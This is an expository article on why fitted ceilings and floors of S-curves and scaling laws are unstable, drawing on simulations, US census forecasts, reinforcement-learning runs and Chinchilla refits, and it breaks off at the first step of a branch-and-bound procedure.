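Zhao and Ren (2026), in *Beyond the Log-Linear Frontier*, explain this difficulty for curves that are sums of several power laws. Over a narrow range of scales, terms with similar exponents have almost the same shape, so a fit cannot separate them, and measurement noise causes severe extrapolation errors. To reduce the problem, they first subtract neighbouring losses from each other, which cancels the floor and lets them find the exponent before estimating it. The corresponding step in the three-score example is to find B from the ratio of the two gains, 0.08/0.12, which does not depend on A. This makes the search for constants more reliable, but it cannot make up for missing measurements, because the ceiling still depends on a small difference between noisy gains.

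The best range of data also depends on which constant the forecaster wants to estimate. *Parameter estimation and uncertainty quantification using information geometry* estimated the growth rate and starting size of a logistic population more precisely from early and middle data than from the same number of points spread over the whole curve. A forecaster who needs only the growth rate for the next few steps can therefore estimate it well from data that are nearly useless for estimating the ceiling.

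### Simulations with a known ceiling

In a simulation, the researcher knows the true ceiling and can check the fit against it. In *Trying to fit a logistic curve*, Cook generated 16 points from a logistic curve with a ceiling of 1 and a midpoint at time 0, then added random errors with a standard deviation of 0.05. He planned to repeat this 1,000 times and report the range of fitted ceilings.

| Period covered by the points | True value at the end of the period | Range of fitted ceilings |
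|---|---|---|
| −5 to −2 | 0.12 | Fitting failed |
| −5 to 0 | 0.50 | Fitting failed |
| −5 to 2 | 0.88 | 0.83 to 1.70 |
| −5 to 3 | 0.95 | 0.90 to 1.18 |

In the first two cases the software stopped without finding a best fit. Cook warns against treating such a failure as a technical fault to program around, because it often means that the problem itself has no useful answer. Adding points narrowed the range in the cases where the fitting worked, but the software still found no best fit in the others.

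A reader of Cook's post tried a Bayesian fit, which starts from a broad range of plausible constants and narrows it with the data, so it always returns some answer. With 10,000 points from the period before −2, the fit put the steepness between 0.91 and 1.01, close to the true value of 1. The ceiling and the midpoint remained poorly determined because a change in one could compensate for a change in the other. Both results match the formula for early data, which predicts that such data can identify the steepness but not the ceiling.

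In 2020, the engineer Constance Crozier animated how a fitted curve changes as new points arrive. She had generated the points from an S-curve, so the formula was correct. The early estimates were still very poor, and even with more than 40 points, well into the nearly straight middle stretch, the fit was wrong. It matched the true curve only when the points began to level off. Gorelik (2020), in *Why is forecasting s-curves hard?*, recognized the problem from work on drug effects, where his rule was that the data should reach at least 95% of the maximum effect.

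Pharmacologists fit the same Hill curve to the effect of a drug, with dose in place of compute. In the simulated trials of *Dose-Response Mixed Models for Repeated Measures*, estimates of the maximum effect became more uncertain as the midpoint dose rose, because the tested doses then covered less of the curve. Many estimates ended up at the highest value the researchers allowed. The same would happen to a laboratory that capped the estimated ceiling at 1 and had a last score of 0.52. An estimate of 1 would simply be the cap that the laboratory chose before seeing any scores.

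*Strengths and weaknesses of S-curves* (Modis, 2007) reports a more optimistic result. Modis and Alain Debecker made 40,000 fits to simulated data and tabulated the expected errors. If the data cover about half of the S-curve and each point has an uncertainty of about 10%, the ceiling has an error of about 20% at 95% confidence. Cook's fits, which failed with data up to the midpoint, used only 16 points, with errors larger than most of the early values, so the two results are not directly comparable. No fixed share of the curve is always enough, because the share needed also depends on the noise and the number of points.

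Modis also warns that fitted S-curves tend to flatten as early and as low as the procedure allows, and that noisier data make this worse. To compensate, he makes several fits with different weights on the points and keeps the one with the highest ceiling. Still, one of his forecasts, for the number of American Nobel laureates, was 18% too low ten years later. The bias can also run upwards. In the drug simulations, the median estimate from a standard analysis of end-of-study data was too high, while a method that used every visit showed no clear bias. Raising every forecast to correct for a low bias could therefore make some of them worse.

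### Why the log-sigmoid's answers vary less

In the three-score example, the same change in the last score moved the log-sigmoid's ceiling by 13 points and the power law's by 43. Both formulas estimated three constants from the same scores. The log-sigmoid is steadier because it also assumes a known start and a symmetric rise.

Setting R0 = 0 has much the same effect as adding a fourth observation with a score of zero at negligible compute. Because the curve is symmetric, its rise from zero then constrains the part that the laboratory has not yet measured. The fitted curve has its midpoint at about 0.8 units of compute, so all three runs lie beyond it and the last one has reached 87% of the ceiling, compared with only 76% under the power law.

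Changing either assumption changes the estimated ceiling, even though the curve still passes exactly through all three scores. If the test is multiple choice and random guessing scores 0.25, the natural starting value is R0 = 0.25, which lowers the ceiling from 0.57 to 0.52. The formula of Alabdulmohsin and colleagues has an extra constant α for lopsided curves. Starting from zero, it gives a ceiling of 0.55 with α = 2, 0.60 with α = 0.5 and 0.66 with α = 0. Three scores cannot determine α, so the forecaster has to choose it.

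A stable estimate can therefore be wrong. Suppose the scores follow the power law with a ceiling of 0.66. A laboratory that fits the log-sigmoid would estimate the ceiling at 0.57. Repeating the test with a million questions would give 0.57 again, with a tiny standard error, because more questions reduce the random error but not the error from the formula. The true score would pass 0.57 at about 3,000 units of compute. If the curve is instead symmetric and starts at zero, the log-sigmoid's smaller spread is an advantage, and fitting the power law discards useful information.

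### Three ceilings for the population of the United States

In 1920 the biologist Raymond Pearl and the statistician Lowell Reed fitted a logistic curve to the American census counts from 1790 to 1910. They assumed that a population in a limited area grows in proportion to its size and to the support it has not yet used. The unused support corresponds to the damping term in the logistic equation. *Using Original Sources to Teach the Logistic Equation* (Shulman, 1997) reprints their reasoning, including their caution that fitting a curve to past counts cannot by itself demonstrate the law behind them.

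Their ceiling was 197 million. The curve exactly matches the counts of 1790, 1850 and 1910 (3.929, 23.192 and 91.972 million), so the reciprocal formula from the three-score example gives the same ceiling, 197.3 million before rounding. The 1910 count was 47% of the ceiling, just short of the midpoint.

The forecasts were excellent for a while. Pearl, Reed and Kish (1940), in *The Logistic Curve and the Census Count of 1940*, compared them with the next three censuses and found that the curve was 1.6% too high in 1920, 0.3% too low in 1930 and 3.7% too high in 1940. They then fitted a new curve to all the counts up to 1940, which lowered the ceiling to 184 million. The typical error over the 16 censuses was 1.4 million people for the old curve and 0.9 million for the new one. Pearl and colleagues judged that both fitted very well and declined to say which would better predict the 1950 count.

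The 1950 count was 151.3 million, while the old curve gave 148.7 million and the new one 143.8 million. According to Texas A&M University's *U.S. Population Data*, the population reached 203 million in 1970, above both ceilings, and 281 million in 2000. A discrete version of the logistic model, fitted to the counts from 1790 to 2000, puts the ceiling at 443 million. Adding thirty years of data had lowered the estimated ceiling by 7%, and adding another sixty years more than doubled it.

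Measurement error explains little of this. Raising the 1910 count by 1% would have raised the first ceiling by only about 3%. The larger problem was the assumption of a constant ceiling. Pearl and colleagues had said that their curve would hold only if the conditions of growth did not change substantially, and that they would fit a new one otherwise. Modis makes the related objection that S-curves suit a stable population competing for a fixed amount of room, whereas immigration to the United States never stopped. The accurate forecasts for 1920 and 1930 could not have revealed the problem, because the damping was still so weak that curves with quite different ceilings gave similar populations.

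### Information from outside the curve

The most direct remedy is to wait for data from both sides of the midpoint. *Real-time Forecast of Multiphase Outbreak* used a lopsided S-curve to estimate the final number of cases in the second wave of the 2003 SARS outbreak in Toronto. It puts the turning point, when daily cases began to fall, at May 24. With data up to May 25, the estimate was 223, with a confidence interval of 200 to 247. Four days later it was 271, and by June 6 it had settled at 249, just outside the first interval. Such an interval covers random error around the chosen curve, and it can be too narrow when the data barely include the turning point.

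If waiting is not possible, other knowledge may supply one of the constants. An epidemic cannot infect more people than live in the area, and studies of how people mix can lower that limit. For a test, errors in the answer key set an upper limit on any method's ceiling. Once the ceiling is known, the midpoint is much easier to estimate. In the discussion of Cook's simulation, the same reader noted that data from the early tail are enough to find the midpoint if the ceiling and the steepness are known.

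Knowing the midpoint can help in the same way. *Simple framework for real-time forecast in a data-limited situation* studied the Zika outbreaks in Brazil in 2015 and 2016, and found that estimates of the final size settled once the data ran slightly past the turning point. The mosquitoes that spread Zika decline sharply from May each year, so the turning point probably came before May. The paper fixed it at the start of February, March or April 2016 and estimated only the remaining constants. The estimates then settled as data accumulated, but they approached the final size only when the assumed date was close to the real one.

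## Ceilings estimated from reinforcement learning runs

A long reinforcement learning run yields scores at many levels of compute, so it is better for estimating a ceiling than three separately trained models. Khatri and colleagues used more than 400,000 GPU-hours on such runs. On the longest one, the log-sigmoid gave a stable and apparently correct ceiling, while the power law gave impossible or unstable ones. Later studies fitted the same formulas to other runs, and the estimated ceilings were often much less certain.

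### The 100,000-hour run

The model had 8 billion parameters and had already been trained on worked solutions. The reinforcement learning run then used Polaris-53K, a set of about 53,000 mathematics problems. The model generated 16 solutions to each problem, and a program rewarded those with the correct final answer. Training repeated the problems several times, so a rising score on them could partly reflect memorisation. Khatri and colleagues therefore scored the model on 1,000 held-out problems.

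They found it difficult to fit A, B and Cmid all at once, so they tried every ceiling A from 0.45 to 0.80 in steps of 0.005 with each of 100 midpoints Cmid between 100 and 40,000 GPU-hours. They fitted B for each of these 7,100 pairs and kept the fit with the smallest sum of squared residuals. From most fits they excluded the first 1,500 GPU-hours, when the score rises quickly and does not yet follow the S-curve.

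The table shows the ceilings for the longest run, which levelled off near 0.65.

| GPU-hours used in the fit | Ceiling from the power law | Ceiling from the log-sigmoid |
|---|---|---|
| 1,500 to 50,000 | 1.0 | 0.645 |
| 5,000 to 50,000 | 0.74 | 0.645 |
| 0 to 50,000 | – | 0.645 |
| 0 to 100,000 | – | 0.655 |

The training run lasted 7,400 steps, with a measurement every 100. Starting the fit at 5,000 hours instead of 1,500 lowered the power law's estimated ceiling by 26 percentage points, even though it removed only two or three measurements, assuming all steps took about the same time. The power law gave the right ceiling only when the fit used late data alone, such as hours 30,000 to 60,000.

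### Why the power law missed

The published constants for this run are A = 0.645, B = 1.70 and Cmid = 10,909. They imply that the score rose more and more steeply against the logarithm of compute until about 10,900 hours, then began to flatten. A power law with a ceiling flattens over its whole range, so data starting at 1,500 hours include a long stretch that the formula cannot fit.

We can reproduce the failure without any measurement error by taking three exact points from the published log-sigmoid, spaced by equal factors of compute, and putting them into the three-score formula for the power law's ceiling.

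| GPU-hours | Share of the total gain made | Power law's ceiling, as a share of the true gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1,500; 8,660; 50,000 | 3.3%, 40.3%, 93.0% | None, because the second gain is larger |
| 5,000; 15,811; 50,000 | 21.0%, 65.3%, 93.0% | 139% |
| 30,000; 42,426; 60,000 | 84.8%, 91.0%, 94.8% | 101% |

The pattern matches the real fits, which gave no sensible ceiling from 1,500 hours, one that was too high from 5,000, and the right one from 30,000. The value of exactly 1.0 may be the highest pass rate that the fitting procedure allowed. In the previous section's three-score example, noise made the power law's ceiling unstable. Here the main problem is the power law's shape, which better measurements would not fix.

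### Three reasons for the log-sigmoid

Khatri and colleagues give three reasons for choosing a sigmoid. One is that sigmoids predict bounded scores better, which earlier studies had found and their own extrapolations seemed to confirm. But a power law with a ceiling also has an upper bound and lacks only the lower one, so this argument matters only if the fit includes early data.

Another reason, that too few points remain once the early ones are discarded, is well supported. The longest run has about 37 measurements in its first 50,000 hours, and a fit that started at 30,000 hours would keep only about 15 of them. Fitting a log-sigmoid can use the earlier points too, but it requires assuming that the early rise mirrors the late flattening.

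Their remaining reason is stability, as in the table of ceilings above. The comparison was not quite even, because the search limited the log-sigmoid's ceiling to between 0.45 and 0.80, so it could never have returned 1.0. The limits probably did not affect the estimate on this run, since 0.645 is far from both. On a shorter run, however, a best-fitting ceiling of 0.95 would have been returned as 0.80, making the estimates look steadier than the data justified.

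A more serious limitation is that the fitted data already included most of the curve's flattening. According to the published constants, the model had made 93% of its total gain by 50,000 hours, when the fitted data ended, and would make 98% by 100,000. The total gain cannot exceed 0.645, so the forecast, which was accurate, was for a rise of at most about three percentage points over the second half of the run.

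The other extrapolations were similar. For the standard version of their final recipe, Khatri and colleagues fitted the first 8,000 hours and predicted up to 16,000. For Llama-4 Scout, a larger model, they fitted 16,000 hours and predicted up to 45,000. In both cases, the constants imply that the model had made about 90% of its gain by the end of the fitted data. A harder test would stop fitting near the midpoint, where the previous section's simulations failed. On the longest run, that would leave about seven measurements to fit after the first 1,500 hours.

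Even the 100,000-hour run did not reach its asymptote. Fitting all of its data instead of only the first half raised the estimated ceiling from 0.645 to 0.655 and lowered B from 1.70 to 1.56, so the score approached its limit slightly more slowly than the first half had suggested. The change in the ceiling is within the margin of 0.02 that Khatri and colleagues give for their ceilings.

That margin comes from training the same model three times with the same recipe. The three ceilings varied by at most 0.015, and the margin is that figure rounded up. It therefore covers only random differences between runs under one formula. Replacing the log-sigmoid with the power law changed the ceiling by 0.095 or 0.355, depending on the starting hour, so a margin that also covered the choice of formula would have to be wider.

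### How the ceiling moves with the method

The rise in the fitted ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61 came from a change in numerical precision. One program generated the model's answers and another trained the model on them, and the two calculated slightly different probabilities for the same word. The training method uses the ratio of these probabilities to set how strongly it reinforces each word, so small mismatches distort what the model learns. Calculating the model's last layer with 32-bit numbers in both programs reduced the mismatch.

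Some other changes also moved the ceiling by more than the margin of 0.02.

| Version of the final recipe | Ceiling A | Midpoint, GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.610 | 2,542 |
| Smaller batches (512 instead of 768) | 0.605 | 2,818 |
| Larger batches (2,048), the longest run | 0.645 | 10,909 |
| Answers of up to 32,000 tokens (word pieces) | 0.645 | 11,272 |
| Larger model (Scout) | 0.710 | 4,242 |

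Larger batches and longer answers raised the ceiling, but reaching the midpoint of the curve took more than four times as much compute. A laboratory with a small budget would see the methods with higher ceilings perform worse, and its estimates of those ceilings would be weak because it would have to make them before the curves cross.

Many of the comparisons that shaped the recipe used only 3,500 to 4,000 hours of training. By 3,500 hours, even the final recipe had made only about 65% of its gain. The baseline method became unstable around then because too many of its answers exceeded the length limit. The fit leaves out the first 1,500 hours, so the baseline's estimated ceiling of 0.52 rests on roughly 2,000 hours. The baseline could not have reached that ceiling, because longer training made it worse.

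Khatri and colleagues later removed one component at a time from the final recipe and trained each version for 16,000 hours. The ceilings were all within 0.02 of each other, including that of the version without the precision fix. They argue that the components partly substitute for each other, and note that the fix still helped the larger model. The short runs may also have exaggerated the fix's effect, and the published fits cannot separate the two explanations. Because the ceilings were so similar, they set A to the average ceiling for all versions, refitted the curves and compared only how fast each one approached it.

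### A straight line that fits as well

Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, compared the log-sigmoid with the log-linear form, which has no ceiling. They trained Qwen3-14B, an open model from Alibaba, once on 48,000 mathematics problems and once on the same problems plus 5,000 coding problems. They fitted both formulas to the first 200 training steps, then continued training to step 350, by which point they had used nearly twice as much compute as at step 200.

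Over the first 200 steps, the two formulas were almost indistinguishable. After that, the run with only mathematics stayed closer to the straight line. The run with added coding problems flattened, and the log-sigmoid predicted its average score better, while the straight line overestimated it by a growing margin. The quality of the early fits did not show which formula would predict better later. In the mathematics run, the log-sigmoid's early fit was slightly better on four of the five tests, partly because it has one more constant to adjust.

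The fitted ceilings varied even more than the forecasts. Cheng and colleagues allowed any ceiling up to 100% and measured compute first in GPU-hours and then in training steps. The table shows three of their five tests: MATH500 (mathematics), LiveCodeBench (programming) and ACPBench (planning).

| Training problems | Test | Score at step 200 | Ceiling, using GPU-hours | Ceiling, using steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
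| Mathematics | MATH500 | 87.4% | 100% | 100% |
| Mathematics and coding | MATH500 | 88.3% | 90.4% | 90.9% |
| Mathematics | LiveCodeBench | 35.3% | 100% | 100% |
| Mathematics and coding | LiveCodeBench | 36.7% | 48.5% | 38.0% |
| Mathematics | ACPBench | 66.1% | 69.3% | 72.3% |
| Mathematics and coding | ACPBench | 72.1% | 76.2% | 74.0% |

The two MATH500 scores differ by less than a point, but their fitted ceilings differ by almost ten points. The ceilings of exactly 100% come from the upper limit set for the search and are not findings about the model. For the mathematics run on LiveCodeBench, the fit put the midpoint at more than a million GPU-hours, although the run had used only a few thousand.

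The two ceiling columns differ because GPU-hours grew only approximately as a power of the number of steps, since the steps became slower as the model wrote longer answers. If the relation had been exact, switching units would have changed B and Cmid but not the ceiling. On LiveCodeBench, this small discrepancy moved one ceiling by more than ten points, even though the scores came from the same run.

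Cheng and colleagues also offer a theory of why both formulas fit. They assume that training mainly changes how often a model picks a strategy that can solve the problem. In a simplified version, both the log-sigmoid and the straight line approximate the score over a limited range, with an error roughly proportional to the square of that range's width. The log-sigmoid's ceiling, A, need not equal the score that the model finally approaches. The theory therefore supports using a log-sigmoid to describe part of a run, but not treating A as the method's limit.

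Their results do not contradict those from the 100,000-hour run, because their fitted range was much shorter and their tests differed from the training problems. Khatri and colleagues drew their test and training problems from the same set.

### Power laws that imply a perfect score

Tan, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, fitted a plain power law to the error rate, the share of problems that a model gets wrong:

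ln(error) = −k·ln C + E

Here k is the steepness of the line and E is a constant that sets its height, not a floor on the error. Because the error has no floor, the formula fixes the score's ceiling at 100%, a value Khatri and colleagues rejected as clearly wrong for their run.

The formula nevertheless predicted well. Tan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters and tested them on 500 problems kept out of training. Fits to models of up to 32 billion parameters predicted how fast the largest one would learn, and fits to early training predicted later scores. The formula also worked for Meta's Llama 3 models.

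Such success is weak evidence about the ceiling, because the best Qwen model still got about 41% of the problems wrong. Suppose the error falls from 60% to 45% as compute grows 100-fold. At ten times the starting compute, a power law without a floor gives an error of 52.0%, and one with a floor of 30% (an accuracy ceiling of 70%) gives 51.2%. The difference is smaller than the standard error of a single measurement on 500 problems, which is about 2.2 percentage points.

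Tan and colleagues do report saturation, but in the constant k, which reflects how fast a model learns. Larger models learn faster, but this advantage grows more slowly beyond 32 billion parameters. This levelling-off puts no ceiling on the score. Their experiments with repeated data suggest one way the score could stop short of 100%. Using each problem up to 25 times did no noticeable harm, but using it 100 times led to overfitting, in which a model learns the training problems at the expense of new ones.

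OpenAI's charts for its early reasoning models cover a wider range of compute. On problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition, accuracy rose from about 26% to 88% while reinforcement learning compute grew 10,000-fold across o1 and its successor o3. The rise was roughly a straight line, at about 15.5 points for each tenfold increase in compute. That line would pass 100% after another sixfold increase, so it had to bend soon. But the end points do little to fix the ceiling. A log-sigmoid that starts from zero and passes through both of them predicts 94% after another tenfold increase if its ceiling is 100%, and 92% if its ceiling is 95%, a difference of only two points. The charts also combine two models, so they do not show how one fixed method scales.

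The compute required can make it impractical to extend such a curve far enough for its asymptote to matter. Increasing reinforcement learning compute tenfold raises a model's total training compute by only 9% if reinforcement learning starts at 1% of the total, but multiplies the total by 5.5 if it starts at half.

### A local slope instead of a ceiling

One response is to stop estimating the ceiling. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained small language models on human chess games and then used reinforcement learning on chess puzzles. A model received a reward only if it found every move of the solution. Most runs ended well before the score levelled off, and the data only weakly determined the log-sigmoid's ceiling. Shen and colleagues therefore fitted a straight line against the logarithm of compute and reported its height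 and slope.

The ceiling estimates cover only ten runs of a model with 20 million parameters, the only size whose scores had begun to level off. The estimated ceilings ranged from 0.12 to 0.47 and were higher for models that predicted human games better before reinforcement learning began. Estimating ceilings for the larger models would have required about ten times as much reinforcement learning compute per run.

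The slope is easier to measure than the ceiling, but it depends on where along the curve the run is. Because a log-sigmoid is flat at both ends, a low slope can mean that a method has barely begun to work or has almost finished improving. Shen and colleagues saw the second case on their easiest puzzles, where the strongest models had unusually low slopes because they already solved most of these puzzles. For their main analysis they used harder puzzles, on which no model was close to the ceiling.

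A line without a ceiling is also risky for long forecasts. The researchers left out all runs of one model size at a time and predicted them from the others. The typical error was between 1.3 and 1.7 percentage points for the three smaller sizes, but 4.8 points for the largest, which had 680 million parameters. They warn that errors for still larger models could be at least that big.

### A stable ceiling in self-play

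Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026) kept the log-sigmoid in *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* and tested how stable its ceiling was. One copy of a model tries to prove 3,323 mathematical statements in Lean, a language whose proofs a computer can check. A second copy invents easier practice problems related to the unsolved statements, and a third, the guide, rates how useful those problems are. The score is the share of the 3,323 statements that the model has proved at least once.

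When Bailey and colleagues removed the last 30% of the data, the fitted ceiling fell by 1.6%. They also fitted the curve 100 times, each time to a random half of the points, and the resulting ceilings had a standard deviation of 1.1%. They therefore advise caution about differences smaller than 1.1%.

Both checks used a single run, so they do not measure how much the ceiling would vary if the training were repeated. A random half of the points covers almost the same range of compute as the full set. Removing the final 30% is a more demanding check, but it shortens the run by a factor of only about 1.4. The score also can never fall, because a statement stays counted as solved once it is proved, and this makes the curve smoother.

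These limits matter for the smaller comparisons, such as the fitted ceilings of 67.1% with the guide and 65.5% without it. Removing the end of the data shifts the fitted ceiling by about as much as that gap, so the ceilings alone are weak evidence that the guide helps. The observed scores are better evidence, since the version with the guide was ahead throughout the run. Self-play's fitted ceiling was about 7% higher than that of ordinary reinforcement learning, a difference much larger than the variation in either check. Bailey and colleagues use the fitted ceiling only to supplement long training runs.

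## Floors estimated from language model loss

A language model's loss has a floor E instead of a ceiling A, and the floor is as uncertain as a ceiling would be when the measured losses end well above it. Language models are a good test case because several groups have refitted the same published losses and estimated different floors.

### What the floor measures

A model's loss on one token (a word or piece of a word) is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Suppose one word follows a certain phrase 70% of the time and another follows it 30%. A model that gives exactly these probabilities has an average loss of 0.61, the lowest possible. A model that gives each word 50% has an average loss of 0.69, and better training can remove at most 0.08 of that.

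*Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo, 2026) divides the average loss over all text into the same two parts. One is the entropy of the next token given the preceding text. The other measures how far the model's probabilities are from the true ones. The floor of a scaling curve therefore equals the entropy only if the models on the curve would eventually learn the true probabilities.

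Nobody knows the true probabilities for natural text, so researchers estimate its floor by extrapolation. Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026), in *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, trained small models on texts of increasing complexity and took the lowest fitted floor as a rough estimate of each text's entropy. The estimates were 5.40 for artificial text in which each token depended only on the one before, 3.81 for text generated by a two-layer language model, and 3.18 for educational web pages. This order is plausible, since richer structure makes the next token easier to predict, but the numbers depend on the models and the formula. When Barkeshli and colleagues fitted a formula in both model size and data to two-layer models that could read only 100 tokens at a time, the floor for natural text was 2.80.

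### From no floor to a fitted one

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, fitted power laws without a floor. The exponents were 0.076 for the number of parameters, 0.095 for the amount of data and 0.050 for compute. Doubling the number of parameters therefore cut the loss by about 5%. The loss showed no sign of flattening up to the largest model, which had 1.5 billion parameters. They noted that the curve must flatten before the loss reaches zero, so their formula could hold only over a limited range.

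Two years later, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, added a floor:

loss = E + b1/x1^c1 + b2/x2^c2

Here x1 is the number of parameters and x2 is the number of training tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues interpreted the floor of this formula, known as the Chinchilla formula, as the entropy of natural text. They trained more than 400 models, with 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens. They fitted the formula by minimizing the Huber error between the logarithms of the predicted and observed losses. This error grows quadratically for small residuals but only linearly for large ones, so a few odd runs have less influence on the fit.

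The fit was meant to show how best to divide a compute budget between a larger model and more data. The floor does not directly affect the best division, because it adds the same amount to the loss for every division. The best model size grows in proportion to compute raised to the power a = c2/(c1 + c2). A wrong floor can still lead to a wrong division, because it changes the fitted exponents c1 and c2.

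### Refitting the Chinchilla data

In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered 245 of the runs from a published chart, reading each run's loss from the colour of its point to within about 0.01. Five of the runs had very little training data for their model size and unusually high losses. The table shows the fit without them, the fit with them, and the original constants, with standard errors in parentheses.

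| Constant | Original | Refit, 240 runs | Refit, 245 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Floor E | 1.693 | 1.817 (0.03) | 1.89 (0.04) |
| b1 (parameters) | 406 | 482 (125) | 463 (145) |
| c1 (parameters) | 0.339 | 0.348 (0.02) | 0.345 (0.02) |
| b2 (data) | 411 | 2,085 (1,293) | 12,530 (61,650) |
| c2 (data) | 0.285 | 0.366 (0.02) | 0.452 (0.05) |

The floor estimated from 240 runs is about four standard errors above the original estimate. Adding the other five runs, which are only 2% of the data, raises it by another 0.07, or more than two standard errors.

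The constant b2 is 30 times larger in the last column than in the first, but the three curves are nearly identical over much of the observed range. The next table gives E + b2/x2^c2, the loss each version predicts for an infinitely large model.

| Training tokens | Original | Refit, 240 runs | Refit, 245 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 billion | 2.275 | 2.276 | 2.268 |
| 100 billion | 1.995 | 2.015 | 2.024 |
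| 1 trillion | 1.850 | 1.902 | 1.937 |
| Unlimited | 1.693 | 1.817 | 1.89 |

At 10 billion tokens the predictions differ by less than 0.01. A higher floor comes with a larger exponent, so the data term starts smaller and the loss can fall less before reaching the floor. The predictions separate only as the data grow.

The original constants were off because Hoffmann and colleagues had averaged the errors of the runs instead of adding them up. This made the error being minimized so small that the optimizer stopped before it reached the best constants, as one of the lead authors later confirmed.

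The same fault made the original confidence intervals too narrow. A common way to estimate uncertainty is to refit the formula to many random selections of the runs and see how much the constants vary. Because the optimizer stopped close to where it started, every refit gave nearly the same answer, and the published interval for a ran from 0.454 to 0.455. Besiroglu and colleagues let the optimizer finish on 4,000 random selections and estimated a at 0.513, with a standard error of 0.018. Their 80% interval is about 50 times wider than the original. Justifying an interval as narrow as the original would have required about 600,000 training runs.

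The paper introduced a further error by rounding the printed value of c2 from 0.2849 to 0.28, which makes the data term about 13% too large at 100 billion tokens.

Even the corrected standard errors depend on the assumption that one exponent applies to every model size. When Barkeshli and colleagues fitted the recovered data separately for each size, the data exponent mostly ranged from 0.3 to 0.6.

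The advice to train on about 20 tokens per parameter held up better than the original constants, which imply about 70 for Chinchilla. The refit implies about 20, the ratio that Hoffmann and colleagues used and that their two other methods of analysis supported. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues, 2025) tested how various perturbations affect the results and also confirmed the advice. For much larger budgets, of 10^26 arithmetic operations or more, the refit only narrows the ratio to between 4 and 40.

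### How the floor trades off against the exponent

Leaving out the floor amounts to setting E = 0, which lowers the fitted exponent. If the true curve is loss = E + b/x^c, its slope on a plot with two logarithmic axes is

−c·(loss − E)/loss

When the floor makes up half of the loss, the curve is half as steep on log-log axes as a power law with exponent c. It flattens further as the resource grows, so the exponent of a plain power law fitted to the curve depends on the range of the data.

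Barkeshli and colleagues measured the effect on six models from the open Pythia family, all trained on 300 billion tokens. Including a floor nearly doubled the exponent and cut the mean squared error almost tenfold. These data clearly favour a floor above zero, but six points are few for estimating three constants.

The slope formula helps explain why the exponents of Kaplan and colleagues were so small. For unlimited data, the curve refitted to 240 runs gives a loss of 2.61 at 100 million parameters and 2.17 at 1 billion. A plain power law through these two points has an exponent of 0.080, close to their 0.076, even though c1 is 0.348. The comparison is rough because the texts and the methods of counting parameters differed.

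Researchers still use plain power laws for limited ranges. *Active Budget Allocation for Efficient Scaling Law Estimation via Surrogate-Guided Pruning* fits a power law to the lowest losses between 10^18 and 10^20 operations and warns that a different range would give a different law.

A plain power law can fall below the floor when extrapolated. Suppose the loss is 1.8 + 1.8/x^0.35, which has a floor of 1.8 and gives 3.60 at x = 1 and 2.60 at x = 10. A plain power law through these two points has an exponent of 0.14. At x = 1,000 it predicts a loss of 1.36, but the true loss is 1.96.

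### A floor that the data leave open

In *Predict before you train*, Uslu, Nachman and Ré (2026) fitted the Chinchilla formula to 136 runs of models that classify jets, the sprays of particles produced in collider experiments, into 210 categories. The best fit put the floor at 10^−12, the lowest value the search allowed. When they changed the measure of fitting error or refitted random selections of 80% of the runs, the floor ranged from 0 to about 0.2, with almost no change in the quality of the fit. The data exponent rose with the floor, from 0.059 to as much as 0.09.

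Uslu and colleagues call the floor unresolved and report only an upper limit of about 0.2. They know the true floor is above zero, since even a perfect classifier could not always tell the categories apart, but they keep the fitted value near zero for forecasts.

Uslu and colleagues trained five larger models with up to 113 times the largest compute in the fit, and all five losses were within 1% of the forecasts. The floor mattered so little because curves with different floors can stay close over this range. With a floor of zero, the fitted data term is 0.926 at 60 million jets and 0.735 at 3 billion, the number that the larger models processed. A curve with a floor of 0.2 and an exponent of 0.075 can have the same height and slope at 60 million jets, and it gives 0.741 at 3 billion, a difference of less than 1%. An accurate forecast at 100 times the compute is therefore weak evidence about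 the floor.

The floor matters more when researchers subtract it from the loss. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues studied how much the loss falls when several models combine their predictions, and what share of the excess loss (the loss minus the floor) this removes. Only the share depends on the floor. Their central estimate of the floor is 0.317 per byte of text, with a range from 0.260 to 0.334, so the excess for a model with a loss of 0.45 could be from 0.116 to 0.190. They found that the share grows with model size, but the growth may be slight, depending on the floor. They describe this uncertainty as the most important limitation of their results.

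### Searching for every near-optimal fit

Refitting in a few different ways, as Uslu and colleagues did, can show that a floor is uncertain, but it may miss other equally good fits. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Bruno Mlodozeniec and Spencer Frei describe a search that provably finds all of them within limits the forecaster sets in advance.

Let F be the fitting error of a set of constants and Fmin the lowest error possible. The near-optimal fits are all the sets of constants for which

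F ≤ Fmin + ε

where ε is a tolerance that the forecaster chooses. The prediction envelope at a given scale runs from the lowest to the highest loss that these fits predict there.

The search uses a method called branch and bound. It works with boxes, each of which specifies a range for every constant and so contains infinitely many fits. The method depends on calculating a lower limit for the error of all the fits in a box without trying them one by one. To make this easy, Mlodozeniec and Frei rewrite the curve as

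loss = E + h·r^s

Here s = ln(x/xmin) is the distance from the smallest observed scale, xmin, on a logarithmic axis. The curve's height above the floor is h at xmin, and each unit increase in s multiplies that height by r = e^(−c). Since s is never negative for the observed runs, raising E, h or r never lowers the predicted loss. The lowest prediction in a box therefore comes from the lowest values of all three constants, and the highest from the highest values.

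For example, a box might cover E between 1.6 and 1.8, h between 1.0 and 1.2, and r between 0.70 and 0.75. At ten times the smallest scale, its predictions range from 2.04 to 2.42. If the observed loss is 2.50, every fit in the box misses it by at least 0.08, which is the unavoidable error for that run. If the observed loss is 2.20, some fit in the box may match it exactly, so the unavoidable error is zero. Combining the unavoidable errors for all the runs gives a lower bound on F for the whole box. The true minimum may be higher, because the fit that comes closest to one run need not come closest to another.

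The search then proceeds as follows.

1. Start with one box that covers all the constants under consideration.
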